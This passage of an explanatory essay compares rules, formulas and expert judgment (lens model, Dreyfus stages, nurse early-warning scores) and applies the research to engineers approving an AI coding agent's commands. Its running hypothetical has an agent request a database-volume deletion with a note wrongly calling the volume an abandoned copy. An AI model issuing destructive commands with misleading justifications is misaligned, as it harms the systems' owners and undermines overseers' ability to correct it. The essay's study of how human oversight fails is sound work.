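Accuracy here means the correlation between the person's judgments and what turns out to be true. The other symbols are also correlations:

- **Re** is the predictability of the environment: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the true outcomes.
- **Rs** is the person's consistency: how closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the person's own judgments.
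- **G** is the match between those two weighted sums. It is high when the person gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the person tends to depart from their usual weighting in the right direction.

The two square roots measure how much the weighted sums leave unexplained in the outcomes and in the judgments, respectively. Replacing the person with a copy sets Rs to 1, because the copy's judgments are themselves a weighted sum. The second half of the equation then becomes zero, so the copy's accuracy is G × Re.

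Suppose an engineer at an approval gate rates how risky each deletion request is. The engineer weighs the cues almost correctly (G = 0.9), the cues predict harm moderately well (Re = 0.6), and the engineer is fairly consistent (Rs = 0.75). The copy's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If C is zero, the engineer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.405, so inconsistency alone makes the engineer 25% less accurate than the copy.

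The engineer can make up the 0.135 difference only through C. The square roots are 0.80 and 0.66, and C is multiplied by their product, about 0.53. The engineer therefore overtakes the copy once C exceeds about 0.26 (0.135 / 0.53).

| C | Engineer's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.458 | 0.54 |
| 0.26 | 0.543 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | 0.617 | 0.54 |

The typical psychologist in Goldberg's study had a C of 0.08, below the break-even point of about 0.13 calculated from the group's average figures.

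*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected the same statistics from 78 papers covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, G was 0.81, Re 0.79, Rs 0.80 and C only 0.05. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, compared with 0.64 for the models that copied their judgments. Kahneman and Klein accept that inconsistency explains much of the gap, even though Klein admires experts.

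The equation supports using written procedures even where nobody wants a formula to make the decision. If a checklist raised the engineer's consistency from 0.75 to 0.95, and C stayed at zero, accuracy would rise from 0.405 to 0.513 without the engineer learning anything new. But a better checklist can't make up for cues that predict little. Even a formula with perfect weights would reach an accuracy of only 0.6 with these cues, and Larrick and Feiler point out that if the outcome were a coin toss, there would be nothing to learn.

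### Broken legs

Meehl knew that a formula can miss something obvious. In his best-known example, an equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the equation, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it.

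In the lens model, knowledge of this kind raises C, because the person departs from their usual weighting over a fact that the formula lacks and turns out to be right. The write made two minutes ago to the supposedly abandoned volume would be a broken leg for any formula that considered only the volume's name and the agent's note.

Karelaia and Hogarth found signs that people do use such information. C was higher in studies of experts (0.17) than of novices (0.03). It was also higher when people had to find or work out the cues themselves (0.13) than when researchers gave them a list (0.03), presumably because people who look around notice things the researchers left out. In tasks with more than three cues, average accuracy was 0.62 for people who had to look for the cues and 0.46 for those given a list. These figures compare different studies with different tasks, so they are only suggestive.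 With the experts' average figures, the equation gives nearly equal accuracy for the experts and their copies, roughly 0.48 and 0.50. An overseer who can inspect the volume, read the logs and ask a colleague is therefore in a better position than one who sees only the agent's summary.

But without knowing the outcomes, it is hard to tell a high C from plain inconsistency. An engineer who departs from the usual weighting lowers Rs, whether the reason is a real broken leg or tiredness at four in the morning. If an engineer were perfectly consistent, the square root of 1 − Rs² would be zero and C would have no effect. An organisation that trains everyone to respond identically will therefore remove good exceptions along with bad ones, while one that welcomes exceptions will get both. Which approach is better depends largely on which kind of exception is more common in practice.

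### Managers and judges who overruled a score

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. New recruits stayed about 15 per cent longer once the firms used the test, though managers could still hire against its recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner on average. If managers had mainly overruled it because they had noticed something valuable in an applicant, their recruits should have stayed at least as long as everyone else's. Employers want more from a worker than a long stay, but that was what the managers had the test for.

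American judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial often see an algorithm's risk score. Their overrides are difficult to grade, because a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss a court date or commit a new offence, so nobody can tell whether detention was necessary. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents statistical methods for dealing with this problem. It applies them to decisions in one US city from October 2016 onwards, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random.

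The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. But the study included only 62 judges, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026), so the successful group is about six people, too few to support a theory of good judging. The result for the 90 per cent is stronger, and it weakens the case for leaving overrides to each person's discretion.

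People may also follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. Albright thinks the recommendation probably changes the consequences a judge faces for a bad decision. If releasing someone goes wrong, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, but one who went against it will look foolish.

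These studies concern systems that gave a simple score or recommendation, most of them designed well before 2025, so the findings apply only partly to AI agents. The engineer at the gate could follow a fixed rule about when to stop the agent, or could defer to the agent. Meehl's argument supports following the rule if somebody has checked that its cues predict harm, and supports deferring only if the agent's assessments have a good record on such requests. An agent's note that a volume is a leftover copy may sound sensible, but no such record supports it.

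### Screeners who caught faulty scores

The hiring managers and most of the judges were overruling a formula that worked, but an overseer of AI is there mainly for the occasions when the system does not work. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova happened to capture such a case when they studied an American agency whose screeners decide which calls to a child-abuse hotline it should investigate. The agency had given the screeners a computer-generated risk score, but a technical fault meant that the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score, and nobody had told the screeners which ones were wrong. The team's best-known paper on this is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

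Screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the agency introduced it, so they were taking the score seriously. But they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. This is plausibly because they also had information from the call, and could notice when the caller's account was frightening but the score indicated low risk.

This is consistent with the hiring and bail results, because a person whose judgment is somewhat worse than a working formula can still be much better than a broken one. Suppose the formula's accuracy is 0.54 when it works and zero when a fault scrambles its inputs. An engineer with an accuracy of 0.405 should defer to the formula when it works and ignore it during a fault. The difficulty is recognizing a fault, which requires evidence that does not come from the formula.

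### Automation bias

People often fail to look for such evidence. Kahneman and Klein cite research on automation bias by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, from around the turn of the century, for the finding that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. An operator with this bias may do nothing because the system has raised no alarm, or may act on a recommendation that other available information contradicts. An operator would make the second error by approving the deletion because the agent's note describes the volume as a leftover copy, when the logs show recent writes.

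*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, reviews evidence of algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake discount its advice even when it still does better than the human alternative. But in other studies, lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. In another study from that year, people with an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it, but much worse than the algorithm.

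People can trust a system too much or too little, and telling them to override it more often may only replace missed errors with unnecessary overrides. Overrides help only when people make them in the right cases. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, which the admissions paper also describes, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Monitoring of that kind adds little protection, and Ben Green draws on similar findings to criticize laws that rely on human oversight.

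More recent evidence from courts shows that judges don't always follow algorithmic recommendations. According to *Man and machine*, judges in one trial followed the recommendations of a risk tool called the PSA 70 per cent of the time, and several studies from 2025 report frequent overrides. The evidence on whether such tools improve decisions in everyday use is poor. In one meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half were rated as having a serious risk of bias.

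In the largest recent test with professionals, Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade, too harsh for some teachers and too lenient for others. They told some teachers, chosen at random, that a fellow teacher had given the grade, and told the rest that an AI system had. The paper appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, and Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* summarises the results.

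Teachers corrected overly lenient grades about equally often whether or not they thought an AI had given them, but they were significantly less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI. This widened what the researchers call the grading fairness gap by 22 per cent. That figure compares two gaps and is not the share of errors teachers missed. Megalokonomou interprets the results to mean that people take a machine's strictness as a sign of competence.

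The design is convincing because both groups saw the same work with the same wrong grade, and only the label differed. The teachers who let the AI's harsh grades stand therefore cannot have done so because the grading was better. However, all the teachers were judging single grades in an experiment, and they may be more careful with their own students, or less careful after grading many essays in one evening.

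Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The age difference might give Klein some support, since older teachers have usually taught for longer. But attitudes to technology also vary with age, and the result for postgraduates suggests that more education doesn't make people readier to challenge the AI. A company that has its most enthusiastic AI users oversee its agents may be choosing the people most inclined to believe those agents.

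A process rule could deal with much of this. If a school asked teachers to grade the work before seeing the existing grade, the source of that grade could not influence them. The equivalent at the approval gate would be to hide the agent's note until the engineer has looked at the volume.

### What a rule needs before people should follow it

Defenders of judgment reply that Meehl's formulas had advantages that most workplaces can't offer. Kahneman and Klein agree on five conditions for building and using an algorithm. Lending, where they think algorithms should replace people, meets them fairly well. For an approval gate the answers are more mixed:

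| Condition | Personal loans | A coding agent's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the list of cues is adequate | Personal and financial data that lenders have used for years | Some obvious cues, such as live credentials, and probably many unknown ones |
| A reliable, measurable outcome | The borrower repays or defaults | Clear for a deleted database, unclear for a bug that surfaces months later |
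| Many similar cases | Very large numbers of past loans | Many commands, few of them harmful |
| Benefits that justify the cost | Yes, in speed, expense and fairness | Likely for deletions and payments, doubtful for rare commands |
| Conditions that will not soon make the rule obsolete | Mostly stable | A new model may fail in new ways |

The last row is probably the most serious problem. A formula that fits last year's failures may be useless against a new model's failures, and people can't tell this from the formula itself. Kahneman and Klein therefore say that people must keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment, but they admit that automation bias makes this hard to keep up.

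Kahneman and Klein also restrict the claim that formulas outperform people, which they say is clearly true in two situations. When the cues are weak, people struggle to detect the patterns and cannot apply them consistently. When the cues are very strong, as with automatic trains at airports, nearly everyone is right nearly all the time, and the remaining errors are lapses of attention, which machines don't have. People have a better chance between these extremes. Kahneman and Klein add that research in Meehl's tradition has produced no clear case of clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula detected, because people learn strong cues well if they get enough experience and quick feedback.

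All this weakens the case for a precise statistical formula at the approval gate more than it weakens the case for rules. Dawes's equal weights required no calculation from past outcomes, only a choice of three sensible cues. Goldberg's copies needed no outcomes either, and a company could build one from its engineers' past approvals. A short written list can also make people more consistent, as crisis checklists are meant to do in operating theatres. The people writing it still have to choose cues that matter, and the neonatal nurses showed how much of that knowledge may be in the heads of experienced staff. Goldberg thought that where data on outcomes exist, experts should act as scientists, looking for new cues and better ways of combining them, and leave the combining itself to the formula.

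### Testing whether experts know something more

A formula that beats the experts on average may still lack something they know. Alur (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, summarises a statistical test for this. It takes the information available to an algorithm, a record of the expert's predictions and the outcomes, and works roughly as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases that look identical, or nearly so, in the recorded information.
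2. Within each pair, see whether the expert made different predictions.
3. Check whether the expert's predictions fit the outcomes better than they would if someone had swapped them at random within each pair.

An algorithm that uses only the recorded information cannot distinguish two cases with identical records. If an expert reliably can, the expert must be using something else, such as a conversation with the patient or an intuition about how the patient looks. In lens model terms, this is a test for useful judgment in what the recorded cues leave unexplained, and it does not assume that the cues combine as a weighted sum.

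Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency-room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. Hospitals have a standard measure for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Using the score alone would have led to modestly better decisions than the doctors made. At a similar level of safety, it would have sent home many more patients who did not need a hospital bed. Yet the doctors could reliably tell apart patients with identical scores, which means they had useful information that the score did not include.

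This result undermines the simplest argument from Meehl, that the expert should step aside if the formula is more accurate. It might be better to combine the two, for instance by treating the doctor's impression as one more cue alongside the score. Letting the doctor override the score at will, by contrast, would apparently have led to slightly worse decisions in this hospital.

The test has limits when applied to AI oversight. It assumes that the expert's prediction doesn't change the outcome, but an overseer's decision usually does. If the engineer refuses a deletion, nobody finds out whether it would have caused damage, just as nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A company could partly solve this by running refused commands on a disposable copy of its systems. The test also measures only the accuracy of predictions, and a company may care about other things,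 such as how easily it can explain a decision to customers.

A company would also have very little evidence for deciding whether a particular engineer is one of the few whose overrides beat the rule. If five engineers share the 10 harmful commands a month from the earlier invented example, each will see about two a month, or 24 a year. By the time even that much evidence has built up, the company may be using a different agent.

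## The case for moving from rules to judgment as skill grows

A company may wait years to learn whether an engineer's overrides work better than the rule, and in the meantime it has to decide how much freedom to give that engineer. One proposal is to have new overseers follow the procedure and to loosen it as they gain skill. The best-known argument for this comes from Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley. They agree with the defenders of rules about beginners, but their view of experts is close to Klein's.

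Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) first set out the full argument in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, a report funded by the US Air Force. They claim that people who learn a skill through instruction depend at first on abstract principles and then increasingly on concrete experience. They drew on flight manuals, interviews with pilots, a psychologist's work on how chess players see the board, and an ethnographer's record of learning to improvise jazz.

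Dreyfus and Dreyfus distrusted controlled experiments because they thought such experiments remove the familiar context that skilled people rely on. One study they cite found that judges applied published guidelines when they knew they were in an experiment, but relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers in their own courtrooms. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought the judges had learned from experience to trust experts, though the judges may also have learned that agreeing is less trouble.

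### Five stages from novice to expert

In the 1980 version, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described four successive changes that take a learner through five stages: novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. Novices recognise only features anyone could pick out, such as an instrument reading. With experience they begin to recognise patterns, such as a plane close to stalling. Next they see whole situations instead of separate parts, and after that they no longer have to work out what to do. Finally, at moments of complete absorption, they stop monitoring their own performance.

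Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, gives a later form, which adds an advanced beginner after the novice and ends with the expert. Learning to drive is one of its examples:

| Stage | What the person attends to | How the person decides | A driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Features anyone can recognise | Applies rules | Shifts to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 |
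| Advanced beginner | Also patterns learned from examples | Applies maxims that mention those patterns | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | What matters to a plan the person has chosen | Reasons out the plan, then the action | Weighs speed, road surface and time on an exit ramp, concludes that the car is going too fast, and chooses how to slow down |
| Proficient | What stands out as important, without having to choose a plan | Sees the problem at once but works out the action | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or ease off |
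| Expert | The same, with finer distinctions | Acts without working it out | Lifts the foot and brakes by the right amount |

At the approval gate, a novice would refuse the deletion because the command carries live credentials. An advanced beginner would also notice that the volume looks abandoned. A competent engineer would have to decide whether the main problem is the disk filling up or the possible loss of data, then check whatever is relevant to that decision. A proficient engineer would immediately see that the danger is a missing backup, but would still have to think about what to do. An expert would free space somewhere harmless without needing to deliberate.

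Competence is the difficult stage. Learners now recognise more features and know more rules than they can handle, and no manual can list every situation they might meet. They have to choose a plan without knowing whether it is right, so they feel responsible for the result, whereas beginners can always blame the rules. Dreyfus thinks people need the elation and remorse that come with this responsibility to get any further, and writes that "if one seeks the safety of rules, one will not get beyond competence."

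The case for moving from rules to judgment goes further than saying that rules have exceptions. Dreyfus's chess example shows only that they do, since a player who always accepts an exchange that wins material will lose to an opponent who sacrifices a piece on purpose. Meehl would have agreed, as his example of the professor's broken leg shows. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also claim that thinking about the steps harms an expert's performance. Their evidence is that expert pilots who suddenly reflect on what they are doing report flying worse. A third claim is that an aid which improves performance at one stage may keep the person from reaching the next. A checklist could therefore reduce a company's errors this year but leave it with fewer experts in five years.

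The 1980 report cites one experiment in some detail. The psychologist Peter Wason gave people a rule about letters and numbers on cards, and asked which cards they must turn over to see whether it was true. Most intelligent people got this wrong. In a later version, 24 people had to check a rule about stamps on sealed envelopes, and 22 of them chose correctly, compared with 7 when the same people worked with arbitrary symbols. Familiarity evidently helps a great deal. But the people sorting envelopes were still checking cases against a rule, so the experiment supports training overseers on realistic cases more than it supports taking their rules away.

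### Benner's nurses

Much of the model's influence in nursing comes from Patricia Benner, an American nursing researcher who applied it in *From Novice to Expert* (1984). *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) retells a case from her later work about an intensive care nurse who knows how a particular patient usually responds. The nurse sees changes in the patient's colour and eyes, and perhaps a tremor, and realises that the heart may be about to stop, although the monitors show no clear change yet. The nurse also knows what to do, such as adjusting the drugs in the drip or the ventilator settings.

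Daily Nurse quotes Kathleen Dracup and Christopher Bryan-Brown, who say that a novice sees an unstable patient just out of heart surgery as "an urgent to-do list", while an expert combines the details into a meaningful whole. In a 1982 article quoted on the teaching site on-linelearning.ca, Benner draws on this contrast to advise teaching proficient nurses through case studies. Benner says general rules frustrate these nurses and usually prompt them to describe situations where the rule would be wrong.

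People can be frustrated by rules without performing worse under them, however. *From beginner to expert* (1992) examined the model among 105 intensive-care nurses in eight hospitals and distinguished four levels of practice, starting with the advanced beginner. It drew on nurses' stories from their own practice, interviews about their careers, and close observation of some of them. This evidence can show that experienced nurses see their patients differently, but testing whether rules make them perform worse requires giving the same guidance to people with different amounts of knowledge and comparing the results.

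### The expertise reversal effect

Educational psychologists have repeatedly found that guidance that helps beginners can become useless or harmful to people who know more, which they call the expertise reversal effect. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, Kalyuga attributes this to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Explanations save beginners from searching for the point, but people who already understand the material must still read them and fit them to what they know, which uses up attention for no benefit. In one experiment Kalyuga describes, added explanations of a Shakespeare text helped novice readers, but experts did better without them.

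Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. The effect sizes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

| Learners | Effect of more support compared with less | Roughly what this means |
|---|---|---|
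| Low prior knowledge | +0.505 | The average learner with more support beats about 69% of those with less |
| High prior knowledge | −0.428 | The average learner with more support does worse than about 67% of those with less |

The percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve. Both effects are medium-sized and in opposite directions, as the Dreyfus model would predict. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. These findings are much better evidence than pilots' recollections, and they make it hard to defend giving every trainee overseer the same step-by-step course.

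This research is weaker evidence about overseers at work, because the "experts" in these studies are often just students who know somewhat more than their classmates. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), an experiment with 93 students learning statistics, created its experts by giving some of them an introductory text with extra examples and illustrations. The reversal appeared in how well these students applied what they had learned to new problems, but not in how much they remembered.

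The studies also measure what people have learned after a lesson, whereas a company wants to know how many harmful commands its engineers let through while using a checklist. A pilot with thousands of flying hours learns nothing from reading "landing gear down", but reading it can still remind them to lower the gear if they forgot. Boredom and redundant reading matter less when the list is short and forgetting an item could be disastrous.

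The working-memory explanation probably carries over to work under pressure. An engineer who has ninety seconds and must read six paragraphs of familiar advice has less attention left for the volume. That would justify shortening the procedure for experienced staff, or moving the explanations to training and keeping only the checks, but it would not by itself justify letting them skip the checks.

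### Early warning scores and worried nurses

Hospital wards allow a more direct comparison, because nurses use a fixed rule and their own judgment at the same time. The rule is an early warning score, which turns a patient's vital signs into a number. Britain's Royal College of Physicians introduced the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. Nurses give points for breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness, for a total between 0 and 20. At one American hospital, a total of up to 4 required no action. A total of 5 or 6, or 3 points for any single sign, meant speaking to a doctor or nurse practitioner. At 7 or more, the nurse had to call the rapid response team, specialists who come to the bedside.

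Hospitals had reason to want such a rule. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, a fieldwork study from Denmark, cites an estimate from before the country adopted NEWS that one in five patients on general wards developed abnormal vital signs. Those patients were three times as likely to die within 30 days. In half of the cases, the nurses did not know that the signs were abnormal, so even good judgment could not help them respond.

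NHS England requires NEWS2 in its acute hospitals and ambulance services, but it is uncertain whether the score saves lives. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, found 20 studies comparing care with and without it. Across the eleven with usable figures on deaths, the odds of dying were 21 per cent lower with the score. But the improvement came from studies that compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, and other things may also have changed in that time. The only randomised trial, with almost 70,000 Belgian patients, found no difference in deaths. A comparison covering 13 million patients in England also found no difference, although the other hospitals in that study used different warning scores and so were also following a rule.

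Scott and colleagues found no sign that the score harmed patients, and most studies find that it predicts deterioration well. They suggest that the problem may be how staff respond to the score. Staff often fail to follow the escalation rules, and other studies attribute this to fear, hierarchy and lack of confidence. If so, the disappointing results may only show how the rules perform when staff partly follow them.

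The score also contains only vital signs, so it can't reflect a change in a patient's colour while the readings are still normal, as Benner's case illustrates. A commentary on *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* notes that a heart attack may leave the total below 5, and that the score raises many false alarms. Many hospitals therefore accept a nurse's worry as a reason to call for help. According to *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), early warning systems often include this criterion for patients whose other signs do not indicate deterioration, though it is not always clear what "worry" means.

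The systematic review *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* found 37 signs and symptoms behind nurses' worry. Nurses often described these before vital signs changed. All of this evidence was retrospective, like the interviews with neonatal nurses, so hindsight might have biased it. A Dutch group led by Gooske Douw then reduced the signs to nine indicators, including breathing, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of recovery and the patient's own sense of being unwell. Nurses on three surgical wards recorded these indicators every shift, or whenever they felt worried, before anyone knew what would happen to the patient.

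*Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) reports on 3,522 of these patients, of whom 97 had an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care and 5 died unexpectedly. Among patients whose vital signs had changed only slightly, nurses had recorded worry and its indicators more often for those who later had either outcome. The indicators could therefore alert staff before the score reached the level for calling the rapid response team.

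Nurses' worry alone predicted deterioration less well than the early warning score, though. In these patients, worry reached 0.81 and the score 0.86 on a common measure of prediction. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher rating than one who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nine indicators and the score together reached 0.91, so the nurses had information worth adding to the formula, as the emergency doctors did with the bleeding score.

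Relying on nurses' judgment would be harder to justify if it caused many false alarms. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) looked at the 18,727 times in a year when a patient's vital signs were normal. Nurses expressed worry 605 times but called a doctor only 62 times, and more than half of those calls led to an intervention the patient needed. The three wards made at most about 30 unneeded calls of this kind in a year. That seems a small burden, although the figures don't show how many of the other 543 worries also deserved a call.

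### Does worry improve with experience?

The stage model predicts that an experienced nurse's worry is a more reliable warning than a new nurse's. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The fifth vital sign?* at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Nurses on four units rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again whenever it changed, covering more than 31,000 patient-shifts. When a nurse identified a possible deterioration, three reviewers who did not know the rating examined the patient's record. The deterioration counted as real only if at least two of them agreed.

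Nurses' worries about possible deterioration were confirmed in 380 of 492 cases, or 77 per cent. The figure was 68 per cent for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79 per cent for the rest. So experience helps, but the new nurses were still right about two times in three. A ward that told its beginners to rely on the score and ignore their worry would lose many good warnings. Newly qualified nurses are not complete novices, because they have already trained on wards, but neither are most people a company would assign to oversee an AI system.

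The confirmation rate covers only the alarms that nurses raised, so it doesn't measure whether experienced nurses also missed fewer deteriorations. Romero-Brufau and colleagues also could not tell how much of the accuracy came from intuition and how much from deliberate analysis, a distinction the Dreyfus model depends on.

The nurses' ratings predicted transfers to intensive care very well, scoring 0.92 on the same measure. The score was high partly because nurses acted on their worry. When their worry rose to 2 or more, they called a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant more than nine times in ten, and those calls presumably led to some of the transfers. At the highest level of worry, the risk of a transfer was 38 times the usual risk but still only 5.8 per cent per patient-day, so a rule that sent every such patient to intensive care would mostly send patients who would not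 otherwise have gone there.

### A warning score built from nurses' charting

If nurses notice trouble early but only sometimes call for help, a hospital could look for signs of concern in their behavior. According to University of Colorado Anschutz, a system called CONCERN is based on the idea that nurses who are worried about a patient change how they monitor the patient, such as by checking more often or at unusual times and leaving comments in the electronic record. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that other staff rarely look at this documentation. On a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a number in red. CONCERN uses machine learning to find these patterns in the electronic record and gives the whole care team an hourly risk score.

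A randomised trial published in April 2025 compared hospital units using CONCERN with units giving their usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that it covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. In the units with CONCERN, 0.55 per cent of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95 per cent in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, shortened the average stay by more than half a day, and lowered the risk of sepsis by 7.5 per cent.

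Patients in the CONCERN units were about 25 per cent more likely to move to intensive care. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed such unanticipated transfers among the bad outcomes the system was meant to reduce. Because fewer of these patients died, the increase looks more like staff moving sick patients in time than like the result of many false alarms.

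This is far stronger evidence than anything behind NEWS. But the system is a formula built from nurses' own judgment, like Goldberg's models of the clinical psychologists, so it does not free nurses from rules. The trial compared units with and without the score, so it cannot show that experienced nurses do better with fewer procedures.

A procedure could do damage by removing variation that shows what concerns the people following it. If a hospital required nurses to chart every patient at the same intervals, and they did no more than that, it would be much harder to tell from the charting which patients worried them. Similarly, if a company made its engineers spend exactly thirty seconds on each request, nobody could see which requests had made them pause.

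### Whether experts stop analysing

The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that the model gets experts wrong. Dreyfus writes that an expert normally "does not even think" but just does what works. Yet when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong chess players to think aloud while choosing a move, they searched through possible continuations. Gobet (2018) points out in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)* that all of de Groot's published records of the standard experiment show such a search, including those for an ordinary position that several players said closely resembled positions they knew.

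Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet’s (2018) “The Future of Expertise”*, reply that Gobet has ignored half of a sentence, since they claim that experts neither solve problems nor make decisions only "when things are proceeding normally". They also think chess is a special case, because a player can picture the board three moves ahead as completely as the board on the table, and no one can picture the future state of a patient or a fire that completely. Strong masters also still play at expert level with only ten seconds a move, so searching ahead can't be essential to expert play.

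Dreyfus ran an experiment to support that last point. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move while adding numbers read aloud at about one per second. He more than held his own over a series of games against a slightly weaker master. The experiment tested only one player. It shows that an expert can play well without analysis, but not whether Kaplan would have played better with time to think, which is what an overseer needs to know.

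Gobet also accuses the Dreyfus brothers of contradicting themselves by saying in one place that experts calculate in abnormal situations and in another that they do not. Rousse and Dreyfus later answered this fairly well by separating two cases. When a situation is so new that no intuition comes, experts fall back on rules and step-by-step reasoning, as a beginner would. When an intuition does come but the stakes are high and there is time, they test it, for example by imagining what would follow or by looking again at details that seemed unimportant. This testing is close to the mental simulation in Klein's model.

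These additions make the theory more believable but also harder to refute. If an expert is seen analysing a situation, a defender can always say that it was not quite normal. On oversight, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both expect a good expert to check a first impression when a lot depends on it and there is time. Gobet's evidence may fit software better than nursing, because an engineer can often run a command on a copy of the system and see the result, which is about as close as most jobs come to looking three moves ahead.

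### Whether beginners start from rules

Klein doubts the model's account of novices, arguing that they do not simply start from rules. The spongy roofs in the fire studies give his view some support. A rule that novices can follow has to refer to things they can see, and these may not be the things that matter.

Rousse and Dreyfus concede part of this. Some musicians learn to play by copying others and experimenting, and learn the formal rules later. People learning a program like Photoshop often read a few pages of the manual and then start trying things. The rules make more sense to them once they have some experience. Even a student driver following strict rules already knows how mirrors work and what a motorcycle looks like.

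This is less of a problem than it sounds for organisations that want beginners to follow procedures. The original model covers only people who learn through instruction. Someone can learn Photoshop by tinkering because mistakes do little harm and a command can undo them. New overseers could also tinker on a disposable copy of the company's systems while following strict rules on the live one.

### Telling who has reached which stage

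The most practical difficulty is that the model describes stages mostly by how a situation looks and feels to the person in it, which a manager cannot observe. According to the model, experts often cannot explain why they did something, but neither can people who are guessing. Dreyfus's requirement of emotional involvement does not help much, because people can brood over their mistakes and still learn the wrong lesson.

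Years of service are easy to count but are a crude measure of skill. The Mayo Clinic study found a difference between nurses with less than a year's experience and the rest, which might justify closer supervision in the first year. But 21 per cent of the more experienced nurses' alarms also failed the review. Prior knowledge also varies by degrees, as Learning and the Brain points out about the classroom studies, so the research doesn't identify a point at which support stops helping and starts to hurt.

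Rousse and Dreyfus say that experts move between stages depending on the situation, and that a new version of a computer program can push them back to deliberate reasoning. An engineer might be trusted to use judgment on database deletions but need a checklist for changes to the payment system. The same engineer might need a checklist for deletions again after the company replaces its agent. A company that follows the model would therefore have to grant and withdraw freedom task by task.

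At an approval gate, expertise can also look the same as inattention. An engineer who approves a familiar request in four seconds, without comparing options or being able to say why, may be at the fifth stage, or may have automation bias and have stopped reading the requests. Until the company can tell which, keeping all such engineers on a short checklist takes the experts a little time, but letting them all work without one could lead to the loss of the company's database.

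## Whether people overseeing AI can develop reliable intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition, but after several years of work they settled on a joint account of when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They published it in 2009 with the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so a company cannot tell an expert engineer from an inattentive one by asking how sure each feels.

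### When intuition deserves trust

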